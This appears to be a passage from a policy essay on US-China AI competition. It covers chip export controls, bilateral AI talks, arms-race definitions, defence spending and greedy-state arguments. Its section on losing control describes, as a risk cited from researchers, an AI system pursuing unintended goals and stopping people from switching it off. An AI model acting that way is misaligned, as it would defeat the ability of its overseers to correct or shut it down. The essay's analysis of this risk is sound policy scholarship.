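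Washington then tightened the rules on chips outside China. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need licences wherever they operate. That requirement dated from 2023, but its status had been unclear since the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). BIS (2026) did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

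Chinese companies could still get around the controls by renting computing power abroad. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes the control on model weights.

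This comes fairly close to Meserole's division between hardware and applications, although he expected the critical hardware to be neuromorphic chips and quantum computers. But the division is weak on the hardware side as well, because a company can rent computing power as a service, much as it buys an application. The controls have also been ad hoc, as he feared. Morrison Foerster describes an expansion in "fits and starts", and The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes repeated gaps and fixes.

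China has responded with its own export controls. From August 2023, its Ministry of Commerce required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It put controls on several rare earths in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October, with case-by-case review for materials meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the October measures after Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month and agreed a trade truce. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

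Few Chinese companies have taken up the offer of H200s. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, and thinks China is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders can more easily estimate how much computing power China buys from Nvidia than how much it makes for itself. By Meserole's reasoning about markets, the controls have probably left Washington less certain of China's computing power than it would otherwise be. They may still be worth having to slow China down, but that was not his reason for proposing them.

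### Talks since 2019

Information sharing, the other half of Meserole's policy, has developed much more slowly. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue between experts began in October 2019, but U.S. and Chinese officials did not hold their first meeting devoted to AI until May 2024, in Geneva. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Formal talks resumed in September 2026. The two governments discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House describes the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

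Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes reports that the governments have not said publicly who will staff the warning channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Trump administration is also wary of expanding the talks. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China would like the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

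The next exchange was due by November 2026, and it is unclear whether it took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, and he said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying, more generally, that AI should always remain under human control. The governments may have counted this meeting as the exchange. If so, the exchange was brief, since Ng reports that the whole meeting lasted about an hour, and it also covered trade and Iran.

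Meserole wanted the two governments to share information about the same technologies whose export they restricted. The reported terms of the September agreement contain nothing about chips. The Treasury led the preparations for the warning channel and helped write the November chip rule, so one department was working on both parts of something like his policy, but apparently as separate matters. If an AI system broke into a military network by accident, an early call through a warning channel might still stop the other side from taking it for an attack. The channel would not help either side judge how powerful the other's AI is becoming.

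### Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that rivals can share that sort of information safely. Their argument bears directly on Meserole's bilateral channels, though they do not discuss his essay. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine the algorithms and data to tell them apart. And because AI is spreading through the whole economy and most weapons, the inspector would also learn a great deal about the rival's economy and other weapons.

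Nuclear technology is easier to monitor than AI because it is confined to a small number of specialised sites. Inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make conventional weapons harder to monitor too. For example, a navy could put missile launchers on a self-steering cargo ship that would look like any other. Oceanalpha promotes its boats for both civilian and military work, and they already pose much the same problem.

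Vaynman and Volpe think governments can use policy to make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to distinguish, though arms control was not the reason for the change.

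They therefore propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies agree on standards that separate military AI from civilian AI. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on different hardware or use isolated networks. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help cover compliance costs and shut non-members out of valuable markets.

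This would require less disclosure than inspections, but it is hard to see how it would catch a cheat. A watermark can identify a military system, but a state planning a surprise would have every reason to leave it off, so an unmarked system could still be military. Separate hardware would be harder to fake, but only if armed forces needed it. The American and Chinese members would also have to work together while US agencies accuse several of China's leading AI companies of systematically copying American models.

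## Arms race, security dilemma or conflict of aims

Meserole treats the size of an arms race as something policy can change. His example is the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other might develop more powerful nuclear missiles, and a nuclear arms race followed. He expects full competition in AI to start another. His own policy would keep the race small without preventing it, and he ends the essay by calling a limited AI arms race "far preferable to an all-out one".

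Meserole does not say what turns a competition into an arms race, or where a limited race becomes an all-out one. The label matters because it affects what governments should do. Two states in a security dilemma can both gain from reassuring each other, but a state whose rival really wants to dominate it may do better to stay ahead.

### Military spending

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace gave one of the stricter definitions of an arms race, which Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under Wallace's definition, two or more countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of military competition with each other, not for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally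 grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Meserole's "full competition" might not qualify as an arms race, since a government can restrict exports and support its own AI companies without spending more on its armed forces.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably had comparable strength and linked policies, but that spending on military AI was far too low to meet the spending condition. He cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on defence-related AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Doubling that amount in a year would increase the budget by less than 1%.

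That estimate is now out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, reports requested increases of about 24% to 34% for the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. The Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that had received $225.9 million the year before. That increase alone would raise the whole defence budget by about 5%. Much of the money would not be spent on AI itself. DefenseScoop (2026) reports $53.6 billion, probably mostly the same money, for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics".

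Congress may not grant the Pentagon's full request. The Pentagon hoped to get $350 billion of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, and most of the autonomous warfare money depends on this, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Without reconciliation, the total would be only about 9% above 2026's, just under Wallace's threshold even before inflation. (The regular budget would grow faster than that, because the 2026 total also included one-time money.) Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department might then give up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. Military AI could therefore grow very quickly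 even if total military spending did not.

The Senate Appropriations Committee has recommended about $1.07 trillion for the programmes its defence bill covers. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, the regular budget would include nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending. The *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the sum the largest regular defence budget in American history after adjusting for inflation, but puts it at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

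An arms race also requires a second participant. The Chinese government announced a 7.2% increase in its official defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Foreign analysts generally think the official budget leaves out a good deal of spending, and China publishes no total for military AI.

So Scharre's conclusion still holds under Wallace's definition, but on weaker grounds. In 2021 he could point to low US spending on military AI. Now the conclusion depends on the lack of evidence that Chinese spending is growing as fast as American spending, and on the difficulty of attributing the American increase to China alone. The Senate Appropriations Committee also cites Russia, Iran, North Korea and low munitions stocks to justify its bill.

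Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply a looser standard and consider arms race dynamics already observable. They expect smaller wars to speed up military competition, because armies try out AI in them and others copy what works. Strategists can learn far more about how AI performs in battle from such wars than from a demonstration. Meserole expects this knowledge to calm a rivalry, but on this account it intensifies one.

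### "AI is not a weapon"

Heather Roff, an American scholar of military technology, objected in 2019 that talk of an arms race misrepresents the competition between countries. Scharre agrees, and begins by noting that AI is not a weapon. Like Horowitz, he compares it to electricity, and he thinks its largest benefits may come from civilian uses.

The competition is still serious. Scharre compares it to the industrial revolution. In 1790, China had about a third of the world's manufacturing, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900, Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans controlled or occupied over 80% of the world's land. A Chinese official who knows those figures has a strong reason not to fall behind again, whatever the competition is called.

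Meserole also says that AI is not a single weapon, yet he keeps the term "arms race". These positions can be compatible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the more accurate term, since it covers competition in general, whatever the level of spending. Citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, he adds that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter an attack. The harm comes from how the rival responds. Both sides may spend heavily and end up where they started, or end up with a worse kind of war. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side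 gained much.

Scharre sees two ways in which AI could leave everyone worse off. The first is speed. Machines react faster than people, so each military may automate more of its operations to keep up with the other, even where people still make better decisions. Eventually a battle could move too fast for commanders to control, and political leaders might find it hard to limit or stop the war. Automated trading has already contributed to similar "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators respond to these by halting trading automatically, but nobody has the authority to halt fighting between two states. The understanding on human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 covers only the start of a major operation, while Scharre worries mainly about what happens afterwards.

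Scharre's second danger is that militaries will skimp on testing in order to field AI first. The American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, is an example of skimped testing that did not involve AI. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre argues that slow bureaucracies do not prevent such rushing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes the Pentagon as adopting new technology at "breakneck speed" and warns that lives could be lost if military AI lacks safeguards.

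Neither danger comes mainly from the uncertainty that Meserole describes. Two navies that knew each other's reaction times exactly would still have reason to automate. Exchanging information might help more with the second danger if each side could show the other that it tests its systems properly, as Scharre recommends. He also wants governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because a government that believes it is in one is more likely to cut corners. On that view, Meserole's hope for a "limited" race is sensible, but it is unfortunate that he calls it a race.

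### When a rival wants to dominate

A security dilemma requires two states that mainly want to be safe. Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, which used sources up to 2019, tested whether the United States and China met this and three other conditions. Brown judged that both wanted security and that both were building up AI because they were unsure of each other. AI also seemed likely to favour attackers in the near term. But Brown found no clear cycle of action and reaction, and concluded there was not yet a security dilemma over AI. The export controls and counter-controls since 2022 look much more like one, though they concern trade rather than weapons.

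Brown's evidence on the first condition is weak. It is mostly friendly public statements, such as Trump's 2019 remark that the two countries would be "strategic partners", and signs that they wanted to settle their trade dispute. A government planning to dominate its rival would also have good reason to make such statements.

If one state does want to dominate, the security dilemma is the wrong explanation. Glaser calls such states "greedy", and Brown notes that he accepts this as the one sound criticism of the theory. A greedy state arms because it wants what others have, so reassuring it does not slow it down. Its rival's restraint gives it time to catch up, and it can use information about the rival's weapons to choose where to attack. Meserole's bilateral channels would then help the greedy state. They could still help with deterrence, since a state has to know about a weapon to be afraid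 of it.

Many Americans see China in roughly this way. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

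Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed case in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so he thought it mattered a great deal who built it first. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country that was well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, put more work into keeping its AI under control, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This answers part of Scharre's worry about cutting corners, because a country with a comfortable lead has less need to cut them.

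Rendall and colleagues see several problems with this plan. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that China might attack before the project was finished and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Even if the project succeeded, Washington would have to frighten Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government, without intolerable harm. And the plan would make AI safer only if the government with the lead used that lead to improve safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do.

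The evidence about Chinese aims is ambiguous. Those who see a race can cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its policy of joining civilian and defence industry. But the plan also describes other advanced countries turning to AI to protect their national security, and Brown reads it as partly a response to them. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies the story supports.

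China's 2017 plan is weaker evidence than the advocates of racing need, because wanting to lead an industry is different from wanting to dominate other countries. The lack of public signs is also weak evidence against their view, because a secret programme would not produce any. Chinese companies' willingness to publish the weights of their models is stronger evidence, though they may be holding back better models. A strategist in Beijing could easily argue that the United States is itself a greedy state, since the Trump administration openly seeks "global AI dominance".

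### The risk of losing control

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would carry three risks for the United States: China might overtake it, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues' account of war partly overlaps with Meserole's, since they too emphasise how hard it is to measure a rival's AI. Each side may then overestimate its own strength, and both could go to war expecting to win. This is compatible with Fearon's view that uncertainty makes states hesitate, because Fearon means commanders who doubt their own equipment, whereas Rendall and colleagues mean leaders who misjudge the balance between the two sides. They also worry that a state losing ground might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. They think a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival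 is fairly unlikely while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but would become more likely if AI visibly began to improve itself very fast.

The third risk arises because developers do not know how to make sure that an AI system has the goals they intend. A system much more capable than people might pursue other goals and stop anyone from switching it off. According to Rendall and colleagues, racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

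Meserole never mentions the risk that a state could lose control of its AI. He assumes throughout that AI will serve the state that owns it, as others did at the time. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which summarises an article by Scharre, still said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". Including the risk would strengthen Meserole's case for sharing information. On his account, a government has to fear that its rival's AI will work. If the rival might also lose control of it, each government has a reason to help the other keep its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They would like governments to share solutions for controlling AI in the same way, even without an agreement. The comparison is imperfect because making an AI system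 easier to control also makes it more useful, which is not true of adding a lock to a warhead.

The same authors say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. That is the kind of security dilemma Meserole had in mind, except that China would be reacting to American statements rather than American weapons.

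### Who has cited the essay

Few people have discussed Meserole's essay directly. Brown complained that very few scholars had applied the security dilemma to AI, but did not list Meserole's essay, which had done so in 2018. Rendall and colleagues cite Horowitz's article from the same year in their 119 footnotes, but not Meserole's essay.

The clearest borrowing is in Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a condensed master's thesis on the political risks of AI and the European Union's AI Act. One paragraph follows Meserole almost step by step, keeping his phrase "from the longbow to nuclear weapons", his two kinds of uncertainty and his two worries for strategists in the same order. Arda cites him once, at the end.

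Arda cites Roff and Scharre among those who deny that there is an arms race, then offers Meserole's account of the security dilemma as the alternative. Meserole expected the dilemma to produce a race, so he saw no need to choose between the two. Arda also leaves out Meserole's proposals for export controls and bilateral channels and turns instead to the AI Act, which does not apply to systems designed exclusively for military use.
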